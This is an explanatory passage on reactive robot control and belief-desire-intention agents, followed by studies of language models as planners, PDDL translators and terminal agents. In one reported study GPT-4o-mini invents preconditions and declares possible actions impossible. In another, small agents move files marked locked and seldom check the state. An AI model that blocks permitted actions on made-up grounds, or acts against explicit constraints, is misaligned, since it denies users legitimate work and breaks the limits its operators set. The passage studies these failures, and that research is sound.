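Gat (1998) recalls in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that the dominant view had been that a mobile robot's control system should have three parts. A sensing system turned camera or sonar data into a model of the world, a planner used the model to choose actions, and an execution system carried them out. An error in the model therefore affected both the plan and its execution.

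In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1985), MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks describes a controller divided by behavior into layers, each of which adds a complete ability to the ones below. He lists eight levels of competence. At the first, the robot only avoids touching things, and at the second it also wanders. Exploring, mapping and noticing changes come next, and plans for changing the world appear only at the seventh.

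Each layer consists of small, simple machines that run at the same time and exchange short messages. The first three layers work roughly like this:

```
Avoid:    treat each sonar echo as a push away from the object;
          steer with the combined push; halt if something is dead ahead
Wander:   every ten seconds or so, pick a random heading;
          correct it with the push from "avoid" and steer that way
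Explore:  pick a distant place to visit;
          use its direction in place of the random heading
```

All three layers may produce a heading at once. A higher layer takes control by suppression, which means its message replaces the lower layer's on the way to the motors for a short, fixed time. If the higher layer stops sending, the lower one regains control. The halt signal from "avoid" still gets through, so the robot can stop for a chair just pushed into its path without first recording the chair in a model.

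The 1985 version controlled a simulated robot. By the time *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986) appeared in a journal, the system had run a real robot that wandered around a laboratory. Both demonstrations concern the lower levels, where the sensors supply nearly everything the robot needs. Brooks (1990) defends the approach in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* with the slogan "the world is its own best model", because the world is always up to date. The robot still has to sense the right part of the world at the right time.

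### Pengi and objects known by their role

In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) apply a similar idea to a video game. The player, a penguin in a maze of ice blocks, kicks the blocks to crush the bees that chase it. Their program, Pengi, plays without an explicit model of the maze and decides what to do from moment to moment.

A classical planner would give every block a name and coordinates. Pengi refers to things by their role in what it is doing, which Agre and Chapman call deictic representation. *Situated Activity*, a set of course notes, contrasts the statement that block 213 is at position (427, 991) with descriptions such as "the-block-I'm-pushing" and "the-bee-on-the-other-side-of-this-block-next-to-me". These descriptions pick out different objects as the game changes, so a rule about "the-block-I'm-pushing" applies to whichever block Pengi is pushing, and the program doesn't have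 to try the rule with each of several hundred named blocks.

An equivalent rule for the box-fetching robot would refer to "the box in front of me". This rule applies to any box, whereas PLANEX would still fetch BOX1 even if another box would do. But if the user wants BOX1 in particular, the robot needs a way to tell it from other boxes. *Pronomes in Behavior Nets* examines this problem in a related kind of controller and proposes extensions for settings with many objects or places to distinguish.

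### Suchman on plans in human work

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, doubted that people follow plans the way planning programs assume. Her book *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) describes plans as resources for action that don't determine its course. A canoeist above a rapid may decide to keep left, pass between two rocks and then cut right. Once in the current, the canoeist responds to the water with practiced skill and may abandon the plan. The plan was still useful if it put the canoeist in a good position to use that skill.

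Suchman also filmed first-time users of a photocopier whose help system was designed on the assumption that they were following a particular plan. The system could detect only a few events, such as a pressed button or an opened cover. If users pressed the expected button for a mistaken reason, it moved on to the next instruction, and the misunderstanding might go unnoticed until much later.

Her evidence is about people, who can fill the gaps in an instruction. Chapman (1989) applies this to design in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, arguing that a plan for a competent user can leave out most of what the user will do and cover only the points where the right course isn't clear. Such plans are much easier to make than the ones STRIPS produced, but the robot must already have the competence they assume.

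### A response for every situation

A robot can also react to whatever it finds by looking up the current situation in a plan that covers all of them. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposes having a planner construct such a universal plan in advance from ordinary operators. For the box task, it has nine entries:

| | Robot in R1 | Robot in R2 | Robot in R3 |
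|---|---|---|---|
| Box in R1 | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Box in R2 | Go to R2 | Push box to R1 | Go to R2 |
| Box in R3 | Go to R2 | Go to R3 | Push box to R2 |

If a colleague carries the box from R2 to R3, the robot finds its new situation in the bottom row and continues without calling a planner. Schoppers's plans even allow for sabotage, because the robot's response doesn't depend on what caused the situation.

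With 20 boxes instead of one, however, the robot and boxes have 3²¹ possible arrangements, or about 10.5 billion. Ginsberg argues in *Universal Planning* (1989) that such tables generally grow exponentially as domains become more complex.

Ginsberg's argument is based on the number of possible tables, each of which lists an action for every combination of sensor readings. If the robot has n yes-or-no sensors and two actions to choose from, there are 2ⁿ combinations and so 2^(2ⁿ) tables. A computer can store a table in fewer bits if it finds a pattern, but there are too few short descriptions to cover most tables. Fewer than one table in a thousand has a description more than 10 bits shorter than the full 2ⁿ. With 40 sensors, almost every table needs about 1.1 trillion bits. Ginsberg concludes that an agent can't go straight from perceiving to acting and has to reason in between.

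The replies appeared in AI Magazine alongside his article. Chapman points out that the count covers *arbitrary* functions and would apply equally to any other computation. By the same reasoning, vision would be impossible, since the number of possible images is exponential in the number of pixels. Real tasks have structure that a program can exploit. Schoppers's defense also rests largely on this point, according to *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (2000). The nine entries in the box table, for example, reduce to three rules: stop if the box is in R1, push it toward R1 if the robot is in the same room, and otherwise go toward the box. The same rules would work for 100 rooms in a row, where the table would have 10,000 entries.

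Chapman supports his reply with a program called Blockhead, which copies a stack of labeled blocks. In his example there are 45 blocks, with about 10⁵⁶ possible arrangements. Blockhead handles all of them with a circuit of 152 logic gates and a visual system that can place and move a few markers on the image:

1. It puts a marker on any block, moves it down to the table and then jumps from stack to stack until it reaches the bottom of the rightmost one, which is the stack to copy.
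2. It reads the label there and puts a second marker on another block with that label.
3. It moves a third marker to the top of the pile above the second block, and takes blocks off until the one it wants is clear.
4. It adds that block to the copy, moves the first marker up one block and repeats the process until the marker is in empty space.

Blockhead never has to distinguish arrangements that differ only in which blocks are in the way, because it removes them all. The positions of the markers also act as a small memory, so the program can respond differently to the same image at different stages. This is a good answer to the claim that a huge number of situations requires a huge controller. But Chapman worked out the procedure himself, and the visual system reads the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation. It can find any block on request because every block is in view,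 whereas a robot in R1 in the box example can't see into R2.

Whether a compact controller exists depends on the domain. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* proves that, in general, a universal plan can't be complete, compact and quick to consult all at once, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. A full table is quick to consult but enormous, while a program that plans again from scratch in every situation is compact but slow.

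### What the robot cannot see

Suppose the robot is in R2 and sees no box. If it has just arrived from R1, it should try R3. If it has already searched R3 and found nothing, it should give up. Its sensor readings are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only current perception can be right in both.

One bit of memory would be enough here, and the robot might not have to store it internally. *Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) shows how agents can simplify their activity by maintaining conventions in their surroundings, including using the positions of objects to record the state of a task. For example, the robot could close the door of every room it has searched. If a colleague then opens one of those doors, the record becomes wrong, just as an entry in a stored model does when it is out of date.

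David Kirsh made a broader version of this objection in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991). He accepted that an agent can do a lot without concepts or a model when its immediate surroundings contain enough cues to determine the next action. But he doubted that this extends to activities that depend on predicting what other agents will do, taking precautions against distant dangers or following advice given from someone else's point of view. In the triangle tireworld, for example, nothing visible at the start makes the direct road look worse, so the driver has to know in advance that there are no spare tires along it.

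Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon raised a different objection in 1993, arguing that systems like Pengi are symbolic. They counted "the-block-I'm-pushing" as a symbol because it stands for something and the program uses it to select an action. They have a reasonable case for using the word, but the two kinds of system still differ in practice. Pengi keeps updating its descriptions from what it perceives, whereas STRIPS carries its descriptions through several predicted states before the robot moves.

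Hubert Dreyfus had more sympathy with Brooks's aims, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he thought Brooks's robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem". The robots have no large store of facts to update, so the technical version of the problem doesn't arise. The regress of contexts never starts because their designer has already fixed which features they respond to. The philosopher Michael Wheeler, however, considers Brooks's kind of robotics the right approach. Neither view gives engineers a reason to reject the layers, since a cleaning robot may never need to leave the context its designer chose.

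### Partial plans and when to reconsider them

A robot can stay responsive without giving up plans. Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, objects to a robot that follows a plan *blindly*, without checking that its actions have the intended effects. At SRI, where Shakey had been built two decades earlier, Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers (1987), in *Reasoning and Planning In Dynamic Domains*, describe a mobile robot that forms only partial plans before it acts. Its controller, the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), draws on a library of procedures that people have written. One for boxes might look like this:

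```
Goal:      box b is in room r
Use when:  b is in another room x, and door d joins x and r
Steps:     1. get the robot into x
           2. get d open
           3. push b through d into r
```

The first two steps are goals. PRS looks for a suitable procedure for each one only when it reaches that step, so the robot doesn't commit to a way of opening D1 before it has seen the door. If D1 is locked, a procedure for locked doors may apply. But unlike STRIPS, PRS doesn't search for new combinations of basic actions, so if nobody has written a procedure for the situation, the robot has nothing to follow.

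PRS became the model for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, desires are the goals it might pursue, and intentions are the goals it has committed itself to. The distinction comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, whom Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) quote in their lecture slides. In his example, a desire to play basketball this afternoon competes with other desires, but once someone *intends* to play, they normally stop weighing the pros and cons.

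Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, set out the loop that such an agent runs:

```
repeat forever:
    observe the world and update the beliefs
    if it is time to reconsider:
        list the options
        choose which intentions to keep, drop or adopt
        if the current plan no longer suits them: make a new plan
    if the plan has steps left:
        carry out the next step and remove it from the plan
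```

Suppose the robot intends to fetch the box, and its plan is to go to R2 and push. On the first pass through the loop, it goes to R2. On the second, it sees that a colleague has moved the box to R3 and updates its beliefs. If it reconsiders, it can make a plan for R3 or choose a different box. Otherwise, it tries to push a box that it believes is in another room. This loop checks the plan only after the robot decides to reconsider, so good perception doesn't help unless the robot also reconsiders at the right time.

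Reconsidering at every step takes time that the agent could use for acting. Ideally it would reconsider only when doing so would change its intentions, but it can't be certain of that without reconsidering. Schut and Wooldridge mention an approximation by Manuela Veloso and colleagues, in which the agent monitors the facts its plan depends on and replans when one of them changes.

### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

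Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette's 1990 paper *Introducing the Tileworld* presented a simulated world for studying such decisions. An agent moves around a grid and scores points by filling holes with tiles, while holes and obstacles appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter controls.

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified version of Tileworld to compare different degrees of commitment. A bold agent finishes its plan before it reconsiders, and a cautious agent reconsiders at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly or planning took a long time, while cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly and planning took little time.

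Schut and Wooldridge extended this work in 2001 on a 20-by-20 grid, where the agent only has to reach a hole to score. Each hole lasted between 240 and 960 steps of the world's clock. They varied the world's speed relative to the agent from 1 to 80, set the time needed to make a plan at 0, 1, 2 or 4 of the agent's steps, and ran 25 trials of 15,000 steps. They measured effectiveness as the share of the possible score that the agent achieved.

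Simple arithmetic shows what is at stake. For a hole ten squares away that stays in place, the two agents need this many steps:

| Cost of making a plan | Bold agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 20 |
| 2 | 12 | 30 |
| 4 | 14 | 50 |

At a relative speed of 28, a hole lasts only about 9 to 34 of the agent's steps. If planning takes as long as 4 steps, the bold agent will often reach a hole ten squares away before it disappears, but the cautious agent never will. In the experiments, slow planning did hurt the cautious agent most.

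When planning took no time, the bold agent did better up to a speed of about 28, and the cautious agent did better above that. The bold agent's lead at lower speeds is surprising, since the cautious agent lost no time by replanning. This may be because the planner always chose the nearest hole, and turning toward each new one isn't necessarily the best way to visit several.

Schut and Wooldridge also tested an adaptive agent that estimated whether reconsidering was worthwhile. It divided the average distance to a square by the number of holes likely to have appeared since it last deliberated, and reconsidered if its current target was farther away than the result. For example, with an average distance of 10 and two new holes, the result is 5, so the agent would keep heading for a hole 4 squares away but reconsider one 8 squares away. When planning was free, this agent did better than the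 other two at every speed. When planning was expensive, it was about as effective as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. However, the researchers gave it the rates at which holes appeared and disappeared, which a real robot might not know.

Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* replicated Kinny and Georgeff's main finding in a richer Tileworld, where agents also had to manage fuel and scored more for matching a tile's shape to the hole. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. The most committed agent did better on average than the least committed one at every rate, and the difference was statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest rates. The t-statistic was 1.1 at a rate of 1, 7.0 at a rate of 20 and 0.7 at a rate of 60.

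In slow worlds, agents usually had enough time to think, so saving time mattered less. In the fastest world, both agents missed nearly everything. Pollack found no speed at which the cautious agent did better, but her committed agents did consider new options that conflicted with their current plans, though only if an option looked important enough to trigger an override. Her results therefore support commitment with exceptions, not finishing every plan regardless of what happens.

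### Three layers

Robot designers reached a similar compromise by running fast reactions and slow planning side by side. Gat describes the resulting three-layer architectures. In one, called 3T, the bottom layer is a set of skills, such as following a wall or avoiding obstacles, that connect sensors closely to motors. The middle layer, the sequencer, switches groups of skills on and off to carry out routine tasks. The top layer is a planner that works out which tasks to do and in what order.

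For the box task, the planner would choose the order "go to R2, then push the box to R1". The sequencer would turn on the skills for approaching D1 and avoiding obstacles, then check whether the robot got through. If a chair were in the way, the avoidance skill would steer the robot around it. If the door were locked, the sequencer might have another routine to try. The planner would have to replan only if these responses failed. Shakey's five levels divided the work in a similar way, but in a three-layer system all the layers run at once, so the robot can keep avoiding people while the planner is planning.

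Such hybrids have worked better than Chapman predicted in 1989. He expected them to combine the worst of both approaches, because planning took too much computation and reactive systems were too shortsighted. But the designers of 3T used it to program several real robots, and in 1999 the Remote Agent combined a planner with a faster executive on Deep Space 1. Chapman was right about the computation, though, and the combination worked because the spacecraft could safely wait for a new plan, which a robot on a staircase or a car in traffic may not be able to do.

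## Language models as planners and as writers of planning models

All the planners described so far depend on people to write their operators, and many also need a lot of computation to search for a plan. Large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues, could help with both problems. They accept tasks in ordinary English, and their training text contains a great deal about everyday objects such as doors, boxes and cups. Researchers have tried using them to write plans directly and to translate English tasks into formal descriptions for a classical planner to solve.

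### Finding a plan

Early language models planned badly. PlanBench, a set of tests that Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues developed from 2022 onward, includes block-stacking tasks with at most five blocks and shortest plans of at most 16 steps. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' plans often looked plausible but broke the rules, especially when the researchers replaced the names of actions and objects with meaningless ones. Asking a model to criticize its own plans made them worse, but using a reliable external checker made them better. In 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, did much better but was still unreliable on larger problems. That year Kambhampati and colleagues still argued that language models can't plan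 but can help other programs plan.

*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine models released between June 2024 and February 2025 on 93 competition problems. The best two, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, each solved 63.4 percent. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all but two. All nine models struggled in a domain where a robot bartender can hold only one object at a time and must clean each glass before filling it.

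Newer models do far better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) tested language models on 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Each model received the domain and the task in PDDL, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each task and no tools. A task counted as solved only if the plan passed a step-by-step check by a program called VAL. For comparison, the researchers gave three classical planners 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

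They also ran every task with random strings in place of the names of actions, objects and relations. This doesn't affect a classical planner, but it removes the hints a language model can take from words like "truck" and "drive".

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu (planner) | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
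| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (collecting samples) | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes in a grid) | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
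| Total out of 360 | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026, solved 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, the strongest of the three planners. GPT-5, from August 2025, about matched LAMA, an older planner that solved 204 tasks. OpenAI's models improved rapidly. GPT-3.5 solved no tasks, and GPT-4.1, released only four months before GPT-5, solved 20 with ordinary names and none with random ones. The tasks were also much larger than those in PlanBench, with up to 477 blocks. GPT-5 wrote one valid elevator plan of 1,729 steps.

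Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu depends on the choice of domains. Without Childsnack, the planner would be ahead by 211 to 201. Running all three planners on every task would have solved at least 253 tasks. Chance probably affected the scores too, since each model had only one attempt. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved 39 Blocksworld tasks with random names but only 35 with ordinary ones. The results show that the best language models can compete with classical planners, but they don't establish which is better in general.

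The models might have remembered similar problems from their training text, but familiarity with the domains can't explain most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's success. In its written reasoning, it often recognized four of the domains despite the random names, for instance identifying Sokoban from the grid and the pushing. Yet the random names reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in those four domains and also by seven in the four it never recognized.

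The language models need far more computing power than the planners, which ran on a single processor core and typically solved tasks within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025 that solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time. Language models can also return invalid plans, which a planner like Scorpion Maidu never does, so their users need a checker such as VAL.

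In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found much weaker planning in Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, lighter models from 2025 and 2026. Neither model solved more than about 20 percent of block-stacking tasks with 30 blocks. These tasks described the blocks in English instead of PDDL, so the difference from Gemini 3.1 Pro's results could be due to either the models or the format. Companies have released stronger models since both studies, so these figures may understate what language models can now do.

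All these results are about search. The PDDL files describe the initial state completely, give each action one outcome and allow no outside changes, and VAL checks the plan against the same files. Every classical assumption therefore holds by construction. If the test included the box-fetching task, with the GOTHRU operator that doesn't mention locks, the usual two-step plan would pass even if the real door were locked. A language model may well have learned that doors can be locked, but that knowledge wouldn't raise its score.

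### Recognizing that a goal is out of reach

A planner should also recognize when no plan exists. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues wrote 50 tasks in English, each with a hidden PDDL version for checking the answers. Ten were impossible, for example because no truck was available in the destination city. They tested two versions each of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, from 2024 and early 2025, using six prompting methods. The best combination, GPT-4o told to think step by step, solved 77.5 percent of the solvable tasks. But in 240 attempts at impossible tasks, the models recognized that the task was impossible only 22 times. In most failures on the solvable tasks, the plan used an action whose precondition was false.

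The researchers deliberately chose models without training in long reasoning, so these rates no longer reflect the best systems. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger models and longer reasoning fix the problem. They gave 1,040 questions to open models with up to 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), including Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Granite 3.3. Some questions were about single steps, such as which actions are possible in a state. Others were about everything that could follow, such as whether a fact can ever become true, or which facts are landmarks, meaning facts that must be true at some point in every plan. In the box task, "the robot is in R2" is a landmark.

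Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about single steps but barely changed those about reachability and landmarks. Giving the models files for recording visited states and dead ends didn't help either. The researchers fitted several statistical models to the answers, and the best one treated the two abilities as separate, so that strength in one could not make up for weakness in the other. This matters in tasks with dead ends, because an agent that judges each step correctly can still drive toward a place with no spare tire. But the largest language models tested were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the gap may be narrower in those.

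### Keeping track of the state

STRIPS computes a new state by copying the old one and applying two short lists. A language model has to produce its account of the new state as text, and it can make mistakes about any of the facts. Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, studied these mistakes in GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, all from 2024. The questions described an initial state and up to 19 actions, then asked what was true at the end. Their method, ProRAC, divides the work into steps:

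1. The language model extracts the initial state, the list of actions and the question from the text.
2. For each action, a separate call asks the model whether the preconditions hold and what the complete new state is.
3. The model compares the final state with the question and answers true or false.

This often helped. In one domain, GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about the effects of actions rose from 45.5 to 91.3 percent. In another, where the description listed every connection between locations, its accuracy on questions about the whole state fell from 80 to 53.3 percent. Wu and Liu attribute the drop to the amount of text the model had to process.

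The remaining errors matched three problems from the logic of action. Sometimes the model changed an object unrelated to the action, or left an object unchanged when it should have changed, which is a failure on the frame problem. Sometimes it missed an indirect effect, which corresponds to the ramification problem. For example, after moving a block from a stack to the table, it didn't mark the block underneath as clear. The models also misjudged preconditions, which the researchers relate to the qualification problem. GPT-4o-mini in particular invented extra preconditions and declared possible actions impossible.

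In the test, the description lists all the real preconditions, so the invented ones count as errors. The description of a real building may be incomplete, so requiring somebody to check the lock on D1 before the robot goes through could prevent a failure, even though the same requirement can lower a model's test score.

Rewriting the whole state after every action is risky even when individual errors are rare. Suppose a state has 100 facts and the model copies or updates each one correctly 99.9 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of making none over 19 actions is 0.999¹⁹⁰⁰, or about 15 percent.

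Wu and Liu don't report how often each kind of error occurred, and the three models are now old. GPT-5's valid plan of 1,729 steps is good evidence that newer models can avoid such errors over long sequences, since a single mistake about a precondition would have made it invalid. But in that task, only the plan's actions changed anything.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, added changes that the agent doesn't make itself. The agent has to move unlocked log files to an archive without touching any locked file. At the start it sees which files are locked. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, it is told that a background job has switched the lock on a particular file, but not whether that file is now locked. If a file starts locked and the job switches it twice, it is locked again. The full history stays in the prompt, so a simple program could replay it to work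 out every lock's current setting.

The experiments used Qwen3-8B from 2025 and Qwen3.5-9B from 2026, two small open models that can answer with or without reasoning first. Without reasoning, 22.8 percent of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. Reasoning before each command reduced this to between 1.4 and 2.3 percent. For Qwen3.5-9B, it reduced the share from 15.2 percent to between 3.4 and 4.8 percent. Letting the agent also reread its earlier reasoning made little difference in these short episodes.

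Earlier notes could also cause errors. In 75 cases, the history contained a correct note that a file was unlocked, and the background job then locked it. Qwen3-8B without reasoning moved the locked file in 31 of these cases, compared with 10 when the researchers removed the notes. The notes had gone out of date, as the stored model that PLANEX relied on could. When the model reasoned afresh, it moved the locked file in 21 cases, all involving files whose locks had switched before. Numbering the announcements halved such errors in a later run, which suggests that the model had been confusing one announcement with another.

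The agent also made mistakes when it had the correct state in front of it. On a set of saved histories, the researchers gave the models an accurate table of all the locks just before the command:

| Share of attempts aimed at a locked file | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 49% | 40% |
| Accurate table of the locks, no reasoning | 32% | 16% |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

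A classical planner with that table would not make these mistakes, because it can't select an action whose precondition is false. The language models had to connect "this file is locked" with "so don't move it", and they did this far more reliably when they wrote out their reasoning. Their actions then depended heavily on that reasoning. When Qwen3-8B was given reasoning written for a history in which the file was unlocked, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases, although it never did so with its own reasoning. Both models are small, and larger ones may keep track of the locks more accurately.

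An agent can avoid some of this bookkeeping by looking at the current state. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also had their four models carry out tasks one action at a time and let them query the state at any point. Any action with an unmet precondition ended the attempt. The best success rate fell from 77.5 to 40 percent, even though the agents could still have made a complete plan first and then followed it. The agents queried the state before only 7.3 percent of their actions, although the instructions advised them to query it when unsure. The researchers compare them to Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents, which finish a plan without stopping to reconsider. Having a second copy of the model review each action didn't help, because the reviewer saw the same history and couldn't query the state.

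### A test of relevance

The wider frame problem, or relevance problem, is harder to test. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, asked models to imagine being a city guide. The prompt lists ten facts, including a broken-down car, an apartment building that could collapse, delayed trains and mimosa flowers in bloom. The user wants to go to the library, and the model has to decide which facts affect the route. Oka then tells the model that a path near the café is closed and that the user also wants to take a train to a museum.

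Each model had five attempts, without examples to follow. Scores were out of 60 and covered criteria such as selecting relevant information, adapting to changes and explaining the route clearly. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, averaged 53.6. GPT-4o averaged 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. None of the small open models, which had up to about 4 billion parameters, averaged more than 28.

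The leading models can evidently separate a collapsing building from a flowering park without anyone writing rules about either, which earlier symbolic programs could not do. But the test leaves out the main difficulty in Dennett's story of the robots and the bomb. The robots had to find one important fact among a great many before time ran out. The prompt contains only ten facts, few enough for a model to consider them all, and includes an instruction to sort the relevant from the irrelevant. It also has no map, so the answers can't be checked against a correct route. GPT-4o scored all the answers, including its own. With one scenario and one judge, the scores are weak evidence of how well these models would find what matters in a real task.

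### Handing the search to a planner

A language model can also leave the search to a classical planner. Bo Liu and colleagues introduced this arrangement in 2023 as LLM+P. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *L3M+P*, describe how it divides the work between two PDDL files. The domain file contains the operators, and the problem file contains the objects, the initial state and the goal:

1. A person writes the domain file once.
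2. The user describes the situation and the task in English.
3. The language model writes the problem file.
4. A classical planner reads both files and searches for a plan.

Suppose the user tells the box-fetching robot, "BOX1 is in R2. Bring it to R1, then wait in R2." With the usual rooms and doors, the main parts of a correct problem file are:

```
(:init  (inroom robot R1)    (inroom BOX1 R2)
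        (connects D1 R1 R2)  (connects D1 R2 R1)
        (connects D2 R2 R3)  (connects D2 R3 R2))
(:goal  (and (inroom BOX1 R1) (inroom robot R2)))
```

The planner finds three steps: go to R2, push the box to R1 and go back to R2. Each program does the work it is suited to. The language model interprets the English, and the planner guarantees that the plan is correct for the problem described in the file.

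Jiang and colleagues compared this approach with direct planning on the same block-stacking tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, which planned badly with 30 blocks, wrote a correct problem file every time with up to 100. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older model from 2024, wrote correct files more than 70 percent of the time with up to 80 blocks, but only 30 percent of the time with 100. When the researchers gave it the description one sentence at a time, it reached 100 percent, so its difficulty was with the length of the text.

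These descriptions were easy to translate because each sentence matched a line of PDDL. People usually write more briefly. "There are 10,000 blocks, and all the even-numbered ones are in one stack" is a single sentence, but the file needs thousands of lines. Jiang and colleagues therefore asked the models to write a short Python program that generates the file. For the stack, its main loop could be as simple as this:

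```
for k = 2, 4, 6, ..., 9998:
    write "block k+2 is on block k"
```

With this method, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved every task in a new benchmark of such brief descriptions. When they wrote the files directly, they solved 80 and 90 percent of sandwich-serving tasks with 300 children, but none with 1,000. Direct writing could also take up to almost four times as much reasoning. But the weaker Qwen model made mistakes in its loops, and one mistake in a loop can affect thousands of facts. If the loop above stopped at 9996, block 10,000 would be missing from the stack, and the file could still be readable.

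### Well-formed descriptions of the wrong problem

A planner can detect some faulty problem files but treats others as correct. In the box example, five small mistakes have these results:

| Mistake in the problem file | What the planner does | What happens in the building |
|---|---|---|
| "inrom" instead of "inroom" | Rejects the file | Nothing |
| The facts about door D1 are missing | Reports that no plan exists | Nothing |
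| The goal doesn't mention the robot | Finds a two-step plan | The box arrives, but the robot stays in R1 |
| BOX1 is in R3 | Finds a plan that starts by going to R3 | The robot passes the box and pushes against nothing |
| BOX1 is in R1 as well as R2 | Finds a one-step plan | The robot goes to R2 and leaves the box there |

Only the first two produce an error message. In the other three cases, the file is readable and the problem is solvable, and VAL would approve the plan because it checks the plan against the same faulty file.

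Jiang and colleagues examined the faulty block-stacking files from Qwen2.5-Coder and found extra initial facts in 64 percent, missing goals in 57 percent, extra goals in 21 percent and missing initial facts in 14 percent. A file could have more than one of these faults. The researchers could identify the faults because they had correct files to compare with, which a user with a new task wouldn't have.

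Agarwal and colleagues measured how much a simpler checker helps. Their system, L3M+P, stores a description of a household, and GPT-4o updates it when somebody reports a change. For example, if Gary carries a red pen from Jessica's bedroom to Alexander's and puts it on the table, GPT-4o has to delete two facts and add two others. The checker tests whether each update fits the types and relations in the domain file and, if it doesn't, returns the errors so that GPT-4o can try again.

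| How GPT-4o received the stored facts | Correct updates, without and with the checker | Successful plans, without and with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| The whole description | 71.5%, 71% | 72.5%, 72.5% |
| A standard search for relevant facts | 77.5%, 92.5% | 80%, 85% |
| The researchers' own search method | 96%, 98% | 87.5%, 90% |

An agent that ignored every update still succeeded in 67.5 percent of its plans, so many of the tasks didn't depend on recent changes. Choosing the right facts to show the model helped at least as much as checking its output. The checker can reject an update that puts the pen on a person, but it would accept one that wrongly puts the pen on Jessica's table, because a pen can be on any table. A person or sensor would have to check the tables to catch that mistake.

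Checking is much stronger when a trustworthy model of the domain already exists. VAL then detects every forbidden action in a plan, whichever program wrote it. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest placing such a checker between an agent and its environment, so that a forbidden action would produce an error message instead of ending the attempt. They did not test whether the agents would recover from the error.

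In both hybrid studies, a person had supplied the domain file. Agarwal and colleagues call writing it a one-time investment, which is reasonable for a household whose objects and actions stay much the same, but less so for a field that changes as quickly as XCON's did. Language models may eventually do more of this work, but Wu and Liu describe a hybrid, LLM+AL, that still needs human help because its language model sometimes fails repeatedly to translate a problem correctly.

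A language model could suggest preconditions that a person forgot, such as that a door must be unlocked, even without writing the whole file. Some suggestions would be wrong, like the ones GPT-4o-mini invented. A modeler could enter all the suggestions as possible preconditions and use the robustness measure described earlier to look for a plan that works in most of the resulting models.

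## How language-model agents fail when their assumptions are wrong

A language-model agent works in a loop. A program gives the model a task and a list of tools, and the model chooses a tool call. The program runs the call and adds the result to the text, which the model rereads before choosing its next step. The agent can therefore revise its plan after every action, which STRIPS could not do. It can also improvise, because nobody has to write an operator for everything it might try.

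A language-model agent usually has no explicit list of what each action needs and what it should change. PLANEX could test whether a plan still worked because STRIPS had recorded the facts that the remaining steps relied on. An agent that writes a file relies on the folder being writable, but its history may never mention this. If the write fails, the agent has to work out from the error message which assumption was wrong.

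### Changing one thing about a solvable task

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested how well agents do this. Their tasks take place in a terminal, where the agent types commands to a computer. A system called AGNI makes an altered version of each task in four steps:

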